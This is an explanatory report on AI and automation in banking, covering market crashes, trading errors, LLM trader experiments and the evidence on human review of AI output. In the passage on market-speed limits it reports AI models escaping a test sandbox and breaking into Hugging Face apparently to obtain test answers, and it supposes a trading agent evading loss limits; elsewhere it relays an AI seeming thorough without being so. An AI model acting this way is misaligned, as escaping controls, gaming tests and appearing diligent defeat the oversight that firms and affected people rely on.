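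The fall in price can cause further selling. If it raises the estimated volatility to 4%, each bank can hold only 32 million and must sell roughly another 8 million. With these figures, the second round is much smaller than the first, and the selling soon stops. It would last longer if buyers withdrew, because each sale would then move the price further.

This pattern is older than AI. The lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026) give two examples. Portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell, contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987. In August 2007, investment funds using the same computer-driven strategies sold their positions at the same time.

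A bank's managers could stop the selling by raising the limit for a few days. This would help if the fall was temporary but lose the bank more money if it continued, and managers can't tell from a volatility estimate which will happen. They also have reasons to raise a limit when they shouldn't. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit in January 2012, during the London Whale trades. The bank introduced a new model that roughly halved the office's reported VaR, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

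### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American shares were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when an investment firm decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index. It wanted to protect shares it owned against a further fall. It could have asked a broker to manage the sale, but used an algorithm instead. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

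Tying sales to volume normally keeps a large seller from swamping the market. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the algorithm would sell 1,800 in the next. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts among themselves. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, so the algorithm sold faster just as those buyers became scarce.

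It sold about 35,000 contracts worth $1.9 billion between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. The official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), found that sellers with a lasting interest in the contracts sold more than 80,000 in total, while comparable buyers bought only about 50,000. Share indices fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not execute them. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

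The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Many firms had systems that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far. This protected each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers, and a few well-known shares briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The CME's pause helped because it stopped everyone at once, whereas selling continued when the firms paused separately.

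Regulators concluded at the time that the large sale, not manipulation, was the cause. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to misleading the E-mini market with orders he meant to cancel, and people still dispute how much he contributed. On either account, a person had written an instruction to sell billions of dollars of contracts without setting a minimum price.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

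The flash crash spread through a whole market, whereas the fault at Knight Capital was in one firm's software. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's system divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Knight stopped using one function, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it in the software. In 2005 Knight moved the code that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't test whether the function still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

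On 1 August seven of Knight's servers worked properly, but the eighth kept sending orders because it could not detect that customers' orders had already been filled. To fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

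People had several chances to notice the problem. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

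Knight therefore had humans on the loop in name, but they could not find the fault quickly enough, and the system kept trading while they looked for it. One attempted repair made the problem worse, because they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. The losses stopped growing only when Knight stopped the orders.

A simple automatic check comparing the number of shares leaving Knight's system with the number customers had ordered could have caught the error within seconds. Another of the firm's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown that triggered when losses on certain strategies passed a limit. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

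### Would AI make crises faster?

Neither of these programs learned anything or formed a view of the market. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that systems that do these things will make crises faster and more severe. They use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do.

When a shock hits, a bank can *stay*, by continuing to lend and perhaps buying at low prices, or *run*, by selling assets and withdrawing money from others. It seeks profit on nearly all days, but in a severe crisis it cares most about surviving, and the right choice then depends on what the other banks do. The following payoffs are illustrative and do not come from their model.

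| | Other banks stay | Other banks run |
|---|---|---|
| This bank stays | Gains 2 | Loses 10 |
| This bank runs | Loses 1 | Loses 5 |

If *p* is the chance that the others run, staying pays 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* on average, and running pays −(1 − *p*) − 5*p*. Running is better when *p* is above 37.5%. If bank staff held varied opinions, their estimates of *p* might range from 20% to 55%, so some banks would stay and buy what the others sold. If every bank used the same model and it estimated 35%, all would stay and the crisis would pass. If it estimated 40%, all would run, and each would lose 5 rather than the 1 it would lose by running alone.

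Danielsson expects banks to use similar models because only a few companies can afford to build the best ones, and most banks also buy data from the same few suppliers. Similar models can act together without communicating. When one bank's system withdraws money and prices move, the other systems treat the price change as new information. Danielsson notes that banks' treasury departments, which manage their cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking.

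The speed of AI systems leaves the authorities less time to respond. In Danielsson's outline, AI systems react within seconds and banks withdraw money within minutes or hours, but official support can take days or weeks to arrive. He also argues that AI is least reliable when the stakes are highest. Severe crises are rare and differ from one another, so a model has little relevant data on them, but people have come to trust it because it performed well in normal times. Danielsson and Uthemann see limits to how much human oversight and trading halts can help.

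*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) cites related concerns from two public bodies. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, warned that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and their trades more correlated. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee linked the same danger to market concentration.

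AI would not necessarily make every shock worse. A system that judged a fall to be temporary would hold its assets or buy more, and could do so sooner than a nervous trader. Bank runs also happen without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, many of them after seeing warnings from other customers online. The theory explains how AI could speed up such a run, but it cannot show how often real systems would take part in one.

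### Experiments with AI traders

Hansen and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an imaginary asset, but replaced the people with language models. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and its price started at 50. Before deciding, each trader saw the earlier trades and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. *Herding* meant following the majority of earlier trades regardless of one's own signal.

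In the version where everyone knew there was news about the asset, the AI traders followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for people. In the other version, where the market could not be sure there was news, the figures were 97% and 51%. The AI traders never herded in either version, but the professionals had herded in only about 5% or 6% of decisions, so there was little herding for AI to remove.

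The AI traders' reasoning also makes the result less reassuring. In one round, the earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. The AI ignored those trades and reasoned that it should sell because its bad signal made the asset worth 30. If each purchase reflected a good signal and the sale a bad one, the earlier trades amounted to three net good signals. The AI's own bad signal reduced that to two, which gives odds of (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, that the asset was worth 100. On those odds it was worth about 84 (the researchers' more exact figure is 83), so the AI should have bought despite its own signal. It avoided herding by overlooking useful evidence, which would not necessarily protect it from a panic.

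A bank would try to correct such a costly mistake. After Hansen and Lee told the AI traders when herding was the profitable choice, the traders herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected earnings per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units. A real bank could not give such exact advice, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right. But the result suggests that the AI traders' independence depended on their instructions and might disappear if they were trained for profit.

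The AI traders' behaviour could also change for no good reason. In slides presented in June 2026, Hansen and Lee report a test with coloured signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the traders followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the traders did the opposite of what their signals implied. The four models tested, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may well reason better about the colours and the other traders.

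Other experiments also found that AI agents go against the crowd. Garcia (2026) reported that language-model investors reduced their demand for a share by 45% when it went "viral", whereas people tend to buy more. This behaviour could dampen a bubble, but if every bank's agents avoided the same share at the same time, their trades would still be correlated.

Hansen and Lee say they did not study the danger of common models. Their AI traders each received a separate private signal, while banks that buy the same data and use the same model would in effect share one. Their agents could then all sell at the same moment without copying each other. The experiment also shows that models from different companies can behave quite differently. When all the traders knew there was news, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98% of decisions and Amazon's Nova Pro in only 38%. Banks would be less likely to sell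 together if they used a variety of models.

### What people can do at market speed

A person could have approved the conditions under which Knight's system was allowed to trade, and made sure it stopped when it broke them. Nobody could have approved the trades one at a time, because checking 4 million trades at five seconds each would take a person nearly three years of eight-hour working days.

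Limits of this kind have to take effect even if no one has noticed a problem, and the system they restrain should not be able to change them. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to obtain the test's answers. A trading agent might likewise get around a strict loss limit if it could reach the software that enforced the limit. Automatic limits can also restrain people, such as the Citigroup trader who in 2022 entered a far larger order than he intended.

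Someone also has to decide what happens when a system reaches a limit. The VaR limit in the earlier example forced the bank to sell 57 million at a bad moment. A bank could instead stop the system from buying and give a risk committee until the next morning to decide on any sales. This would expose the bank to another day's losses but avoid adding to a panic that might soon pass. Banks can set such rules when markets are calm and they have time to test what would happen if other banks used the same rules.

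Trading halts can give people time to check whether a price reflects news or a fault. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to make that check. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short, though it did let buyers' orders build up.

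Halts can also make a fall worse. China introduced trading halts at the start of 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they had closed the market on two days. Investors who expected a halt had hurried to sell before it. A bank that still needs cash when a halt stops it selling shares may sell bonds or withdraw money from other banks instead.

People can correct some mistakes afterwards, as exchanges did by cancelling trades in 2010 and as banks do with overlays. This works best before anyone has relied on the result. An exchange can cancel a trade within hours, but Zillow could not return the thousands of homes it had bought to their former owners.

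After a halt, someone must decide whether to turn the system back on. If the model was wrong because conditions had changed, it will probably still be wrong an hour later, so the bank will have to manage without it for a while. A bank that lets AI run its treasury therefore needs staff who can raise cash and meet payments without it, and have practised doing so before a crisis.

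## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Halts and limits depend on people who can tell when a system has gone wrong, and so does the everyday arrangement in which AI assists and a person decides. A *reviewer* is a person who checks an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. Reviewers make decisions more accurate only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

Whether a reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce depends on how accurate the machine already is. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of a machine's wrong answers and mistakenly changes 5% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions by each of two machines. All figures are illustrative.

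| | Machine that errs in 10% of cases | Machine that errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 105 | 61 |

The same reviewer makes the first machine's results slightly worse and triples the second machine's errors. To avoid increasing the second machine's total errors, the reviewer would have to wrongly change fewer than 1 in 120 of its right answers.

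Counting errors can mislead, though, if some cost far more than others. If each of the eight corrected errors would have cost the bank $50,000, and each of the 49 spoiled answers loses it a customer worth $500, the review saves $400,000 and loses about $25,000. A bank may therefore want a reviewer who lowers accuracy, if that reviewer catches the expensive mistakes.

### People and AI in experiments

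*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

The combination of people and AI fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 on a scale called Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, the combination would score about 2.3 points below the better of the two and 6.4 points above people alone. A bank that compared its staff's results before and after they got an AI tool would see only the gain, and might never learn that the tool would have done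 better without them.

The shortfall was slightly larger (0.27) in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does when approving or refusing a loan. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better than either alone. That gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. On this evidence, AI might help a banker more with drafting a credit memo than with deciding whether to lend.

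Relative ability mattered even more. Adding the AI improved people's results by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding people worsened the AI's results by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but together they managed only 69%. The participants would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI, so they must have rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones. In another experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

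This is awkward for banks, which have the most reason to use AI where it outperforms their staff. The car lender's underwriters did much worse than its machine on risky loans. If the lender had required them to approve the machine's decisions, they might well have made those decisions worse.

However, "the better of the two" is a demanding benchmark. A bank may not know in advance which one is better, and picking the winner afterwards partly rewards luck. A reviewer's main advantage in lending is also missing from the experiments, because a loan officer may have heard something that nobody recorded, while the people judging hotel reviews read the same text as the AI. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people weigh a machine's answer against their own than of what they can add to it.

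Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), published by the same researchers in October 2026, analysed 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also measured the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, cannot show whether adding a person improved on the AI's results, which a bank would need to know before deciding to keep the reviewer.

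AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for this second analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a small check, so an undetected error could have affected the averages. But the result closely matches the earlier one, even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

Participants in the earlier experiments included doctors, students and people recruited online. The closest evidence on bankers still comes from the Zhejiang lender, where giving officers the final say made almost no difference to profit.

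### Trusting the machine too much or too little

In flight-simulation experiments in the 1990s, psychologists asked some volunteers to monitor instruments by themselves and gave others a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the volunteers who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those working without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine too little.

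People may look less carefully when AI marks things for them. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study of doctors watching colonoscopy videos. Their eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI marked suspicious growths.

It is partly sensible for reviewers to pay less attention when errors are rare. A reviewer who checks 40 loans a day for a model that errs once in 200 will meet about one error a week, and careful work on the other 199 produces nothing visible. But the reviewer doesn't know which loan the model got wrong. Seeing the machine's answer first may also make it hard to form an independent view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before making their own.

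People can also become less willing to rely on a machine after seeing it make mistakes, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. In forecasting experiments, participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

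If a bank's model approves a loan to a fraudster, loan officers who hear about it might spend the next month refusing sound applicants whom the model has approved. They can't tell from one error whether their distrust is justified. It may be if the model has a fault that will recur, such as reading Japanese yen as dollars. But if the loan was one of the 2% of cases that the model was always going to get wrong, they are rejecting good advice.

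Supervisors worry mostly about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answers too readily. This bias alone can't make a person and a machine together less accurate than the machine, because a person who accepts every answer gets exactly the machine's results. When adding a person lowers accuracy, as with the hotel reviews, that person must have rejected correct answers. Automation bias does harm when reviewers miss the rare, costly errors that the bank employed them to catch.

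### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the size of the order by looking at a single field on the screen. A data feed had failed, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus 1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

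A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader did not scroll through the rest before overriding every warning that allowed it. The warning about the order's total size did not give the amount, again because market data were missing. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, found that 65 of the 711 warnings were "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override. These stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK". The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticised how easily traders could click through the warnings that were not hard blocks.

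An algorithm started selling at 8:56. Automatic controls suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges across Europe. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

The monitoring staff did not stop the order either. One team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders; its staff were phoning other trading desks to find out why the market had fallen. A second team missed most of the alerts it should have received because its software had filtered them out. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

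The trader found the mistake at 9:07 on a different screen, which showed how much Citigroup stood to gain or lose if share prices moved. The trader expected it to show that the bank would gain if about $1.1 billion of shares rose, but it showed a large and growing bet on a fall. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

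A person, not an AI, made this error, and software correctly warned that something was wrong. But the trader was also reviewing a machine's output, and within a few minutes both trusted a false number and dismissed hundreds of accurate warnings. Fortune (2024) quotes the FCA's view that well-designed pop-ups can help traders pause and review an order, but a list of 711 warnings with a button to dismiss them hardly does that.

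The trader finally noticed the problem by comparing the screen with a figure worked out beforehand. The first check had also used an expected figure, but the order screen happened to repeat the number the trader had typed. Checking is therefore much more useful if the reviewer can compare the output with something that didn't come from the same input. Citigroup's New York desk had an automatic limit on the total value of such orders, but the London desk did not. That limit would have stopped this order whether or not anyone read the warnings.

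### More to approve and less time for each approval

A reviewer of a conventional credit model checks one number and a few reasons for it. An AI agent that prepares a loan proposal might open 30 documents, build a spreadsheet, look up competitors and write 20 pages. The reviewer sees the pages, but the mistake may be in the choice of documents. If the agent mistook one subsidiary's debt for the whole group's, the proposal will still look consistent because every later calculation will match that figure.

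Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make oversight harder because they produce plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the explanations may not reflect what drove the agents' choices. Agents also ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An employee who supervises several agents can quickly run out of time to review their requests. If five agents each request approval 40 times a day, the employee has about two minutes per request in a seven-hour day, even with no other work. If the bank doubles the number of agents to get more from its investment, that falls to about one minute, but the bank's records will still show that a person approved every step.

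The person supervising an agent is often also its user. A banker who needs a presentation within half an hour has a reason to approve the agent's next step, much as an underwriter competing for loans has a reason to approve an applicant.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from software developers. According to research it cites, experienced developers trusted agents to follow their plans and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Bankers may be more careful, or they may make similar assumptions, such as that a spreadsheet is sound because its balance sheet balances. Measuring how often bankers approve agents' mistakes would require a separate experiment.

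Chris Churchman, the Goldman Sachs partner who runs Marquee, described how his team pressed the platform's AI hard about its work during development. The AI replied, in effect, that it was better at seeming thorough than at being thorough, according to HotNews' *Un important bancher explică paradoxul cu care se confruntă Wall Street*, which relays a CNBC report. One such reply does not measure how thorough the AI is. But if it is accurate, reviewers who take a careful presentation as a sign of careful analysis could miss the AI's errors.

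### Does using AI weaken the skill to check it?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation. Yet they must step in when the machine fails, which is usually when the job is hardest. For example, treasury staff who must raise cash when an AI system fails may hardly have done so for years.

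The best-known measurement of such a loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

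The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

The later group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but the groups could have differed in other ways. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford University, noted that Budzyń's team did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change. A later review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill, and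 added the time of year and trends unrelated to AI as possible explanations for the decline.

A newer trial did not find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations at the start, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

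The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations at the start and 39.5% while they had the AI. Afterwards the rate was 36.3%, but that overstates how well the group did, because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase. After allowing for differences between the doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change from the start. These doctors were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error narrowly excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, though the two studies counted different growths. Together, the studies suggest that loss of skill is a real possibility but far from a general rule.

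Screening payments for fraud and checking a spreadsheet for errors resemble a colonoscopy because staff search mostly normal material for something rare, and AI can highlight suspicious items. Credit and investment decisions are less similar because they involve weighing evidence rather than spotting it. Banks would also find it harder than clinics to notice a decline in staff performance. A clinic can compare detection rates after a few months, while a lender may wait years for bad loans to default and then have to separate the effects of poor judgement from those of a weak economy.

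### How junior bankers learn to judge

New analysts may never acquire the kind of skill that the Polish doctors had built up over decades. Churchman warned that people in finance could hand over their reasoning to AI models and lose the ability to reason from first principles, just as people who rely on Google Maps lose their sense of direction. He argued that people learn finance by doing it, partly because much of the knowledge isn't written down. Junior traders, for example, learn by answering clients' requests for prices while experienced traders supervise them. According to HotNews, he said a bank could certainly automate this work, but might then have no senior traders who fully understand it. He said Goldman had not yet worked out how to manage the change.

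A shortage of experienced reviewers would take years to appear. Suppose a bank hires 100 analysts a year, and ten of them are still there as senior bankers a decade later. Cutting the intake to 50 would save money immediately but eventually leave the bank with five senior bankers from that year instead of ten. Adams (2026), in *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, points out that the chief executive who makes the cut in 2027 may be gone by 2037. Adams coaches candidates for finance jobs, so he has an interest in banks continuing to hire them. But the incentive he describes is real, and banks also have less reason to train people well if they may lose them to competitors that did not pay for the training.

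One reply is that training can change with the work. Adams himself expects juniors to take on senior skills earlier, and cites a PwC analysis of 2.4 million entry-level US jobs. It found that the jobs most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills such as leadership, which employers used to expect of senior staff. This is evidence of what employers want, but it doesn't show whether a 23-year-old can learn to judge a company's accounts without having worked through many of them.

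Few bankers can now price a bond with pencil and paper, and losing that skill has done no harm. The skills worth protecting are those that reviewers use to notice errors. An analyst can probably always leave spreadsheet formatting to an agent, but one who has never forecast a retailer's rent may not notice when the agent leaves rent out of a forecast. Banks could have juniors make some forecasts by hand before they see the agent's version. This would give the juniors practice and the bank an independent check, but it would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

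## How the design of the workflow changes the result

A bank can change the order of work without changing the banker or the agent, for example by having a junior banker forecast a retailer's rent before seeing the agent's figure. It can also choose which cases people see, how long they have for each and what they must write down. These choices affect whether reviewers remove more errors than they add.

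### When review reduces errors

Review reduces the number of errors when

(share of errors caught × error rate) > (share of right answers spoiled × share of right answers).

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 400 wrong, an error rate of 4%. A reviewer who checks every case catches 30% of the errors (120) but wrongly changes 2% of the 9,600 correct decisions (192), so the bank ends up with 472 errors. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 48% of the errors or wrongly change only 1.25% of the correct decisions.

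Now suppose the reviewer sees only the 1,000 cases where the AI's confidence is lowest, which contain 200 of the errors. With more time for each case, the reviewer catches 60% of those errors (120). Because these are close calls, the reviewer also turns a larger share of right answers into wrong ones, 5% of 800 (40). That leaves 320 errors: 200 in cases nobody reviewed, 80 the reviewer missed and 40 the reviewer introduced. The reviewer catches 120 errors in both workflows, so the whole improvement comes from showing the reviewer fewer right answers that could be changed to wrong ones.

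The comparison changes if some errors cost much more than others. Suppose 390 of the AI's errors cost $2,000 each, but the other ten are on large loans and cost $300,000 each. Spoiling a right answer costs $500 on an ordinary loan and $20,000 on a large one. The bank has 200 large loans, and the AI was confident about all of them. The table uses the same rates as before for catching errors and spoiling right answers, with the higher pair for any group that is reviewed more closely.

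| Cases a person reviews | Errors left | Saving compared with no review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | None |
| All 10,000 | 472 | $0.96 million |
| The 1,000 least certain | 320 | $0.22 million |
| The 1,000 least certain and the 200 largest | 324 | $1.83 million |

Checking every case leaves the most errors, but it saves over four times as much as checking only the uncertain cases because it catches three of the ten expensive mistakes. Checking the largest loans as well as the uncertain cases saves even more. These savings don't account for reviewers' pay. At $20 a case, checking all 10,000 would cost $200,000. Checking the 1,200 cases in the last row would cost $120,000 even at $100 a case.

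### Who judges first

In the simplest workflow, the reviewer sees the AI's answer and accepts or changes it. This is quick but encourages automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an answer. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four.

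Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The other designs forced some thought. In one, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who immediately saw its suggestion, with an explanation, did so only 8% of the time. Designs that forced people to think raised that figure to 27% and reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%.

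Overall accuracy, however, was 56% with the immediate suggestion and 57% with forced thought, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI was wrong on 25 of every 100 questions. The reported averages imply that forced thought gained about five correct answers on those 25 and lost about four on the other 75, so it barely met the condition for useful review. It could still benefit a bank that loses far more from missed errors than from correct answers that reviewers wrongly change.

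Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so a 30-second wait may work as well as asking for a first answer. People also tended to handle the AI's mistakes better when they liked and trusted the system less, which is a problem for a bank that chooses software by asking staff what they prefer. On the full task, which included picking the best replacement, only participants who enjoyed demanding thought clearly benefited. Loan officers know their subject better than these participants knew nutrition. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier research on predicting loan defaults, in which people made better decisions when they formed their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

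But people who judge first may cling to their first answer. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a blog post, quotes a study of radiologists who gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored that both opinions partly came from the same evidence. The study concluded that, unless doctors could correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI.

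Counting the same evidence twice can badly distort a credit decision. Suppose 10% of similar applicants default, so the odds of default are 1 to 9, and falling sales triple those odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance of default. A loan officer notices the falling sales in the accounts, and the AI, which has read the same accounts, also warns of high risk. If the officer treats the warning as new evidence and triples the odds again, the estimate rises to 50%.

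*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically analyses the mistake of double-counting information that the person and the AI share. When the two have mostly different information, the person still benefits from the AI despite double-counting. When more of their information overlaps, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and the employer should withhold it, but a sufficiently capable AI still helps. A bank could reduce double-counting by having the AI list the evidence behind its score, so that the officer can see what is new.

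People may also make less effort when they expect the machine to be right. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications. Those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. In the theoretical model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans), an employer who needs people to make an effort is more likely to leave them the decision, and to spend less on making the AI reliable. Few banks would choose to buy a worse model, but they can get some of the same effort from staff by asking for their view before showing them the AI's.

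### Two opinions and a third

A person and an AI can also judge the same case separately, with a third party deciding only if they disagree. Breast-screening programmes in several European countries have long used two radiologists this way.

Suppose the AI errs in 4% of yes-or-no lending decisions and a person in 10%, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong in 0.4% of cases, and nobody will notice because they agree. They will disagree in 13.2%. If a third person settles 85% of the disputes correctly, the final error rate is about 2.4%, or 238 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with 400 if the AI decided alone.

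The benefit shrinks if the two opinions share a source of error. If misleading accounts lead the person to err in half of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and the person still errs in 10% of cases overall, 350 errors remain. The method is also expensive because the bank has to pay one person to judge all 10,000 cases and another to settle more than 1,000 disputes. It therefore makes more sense for large corporate loans than for credit cards.

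*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a mathematical result that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the person and the AI generally cannot do better than both. In the example, always siding with the more accurate party would reproduce the AI's 400 errors. The third opinion helps because it adds a fresh look at the particular case.

### Routing by confidence

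The second workflow in the 10,000-case example sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) is the most direct test of this idea. About 3,500 online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers *calibrated* the AI's estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

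In a first round, all participants saw the AI's estimate. When the estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. The researchers used these results to design several workflows and tested them on new participants.

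| Workflow | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |
| AI decides the confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
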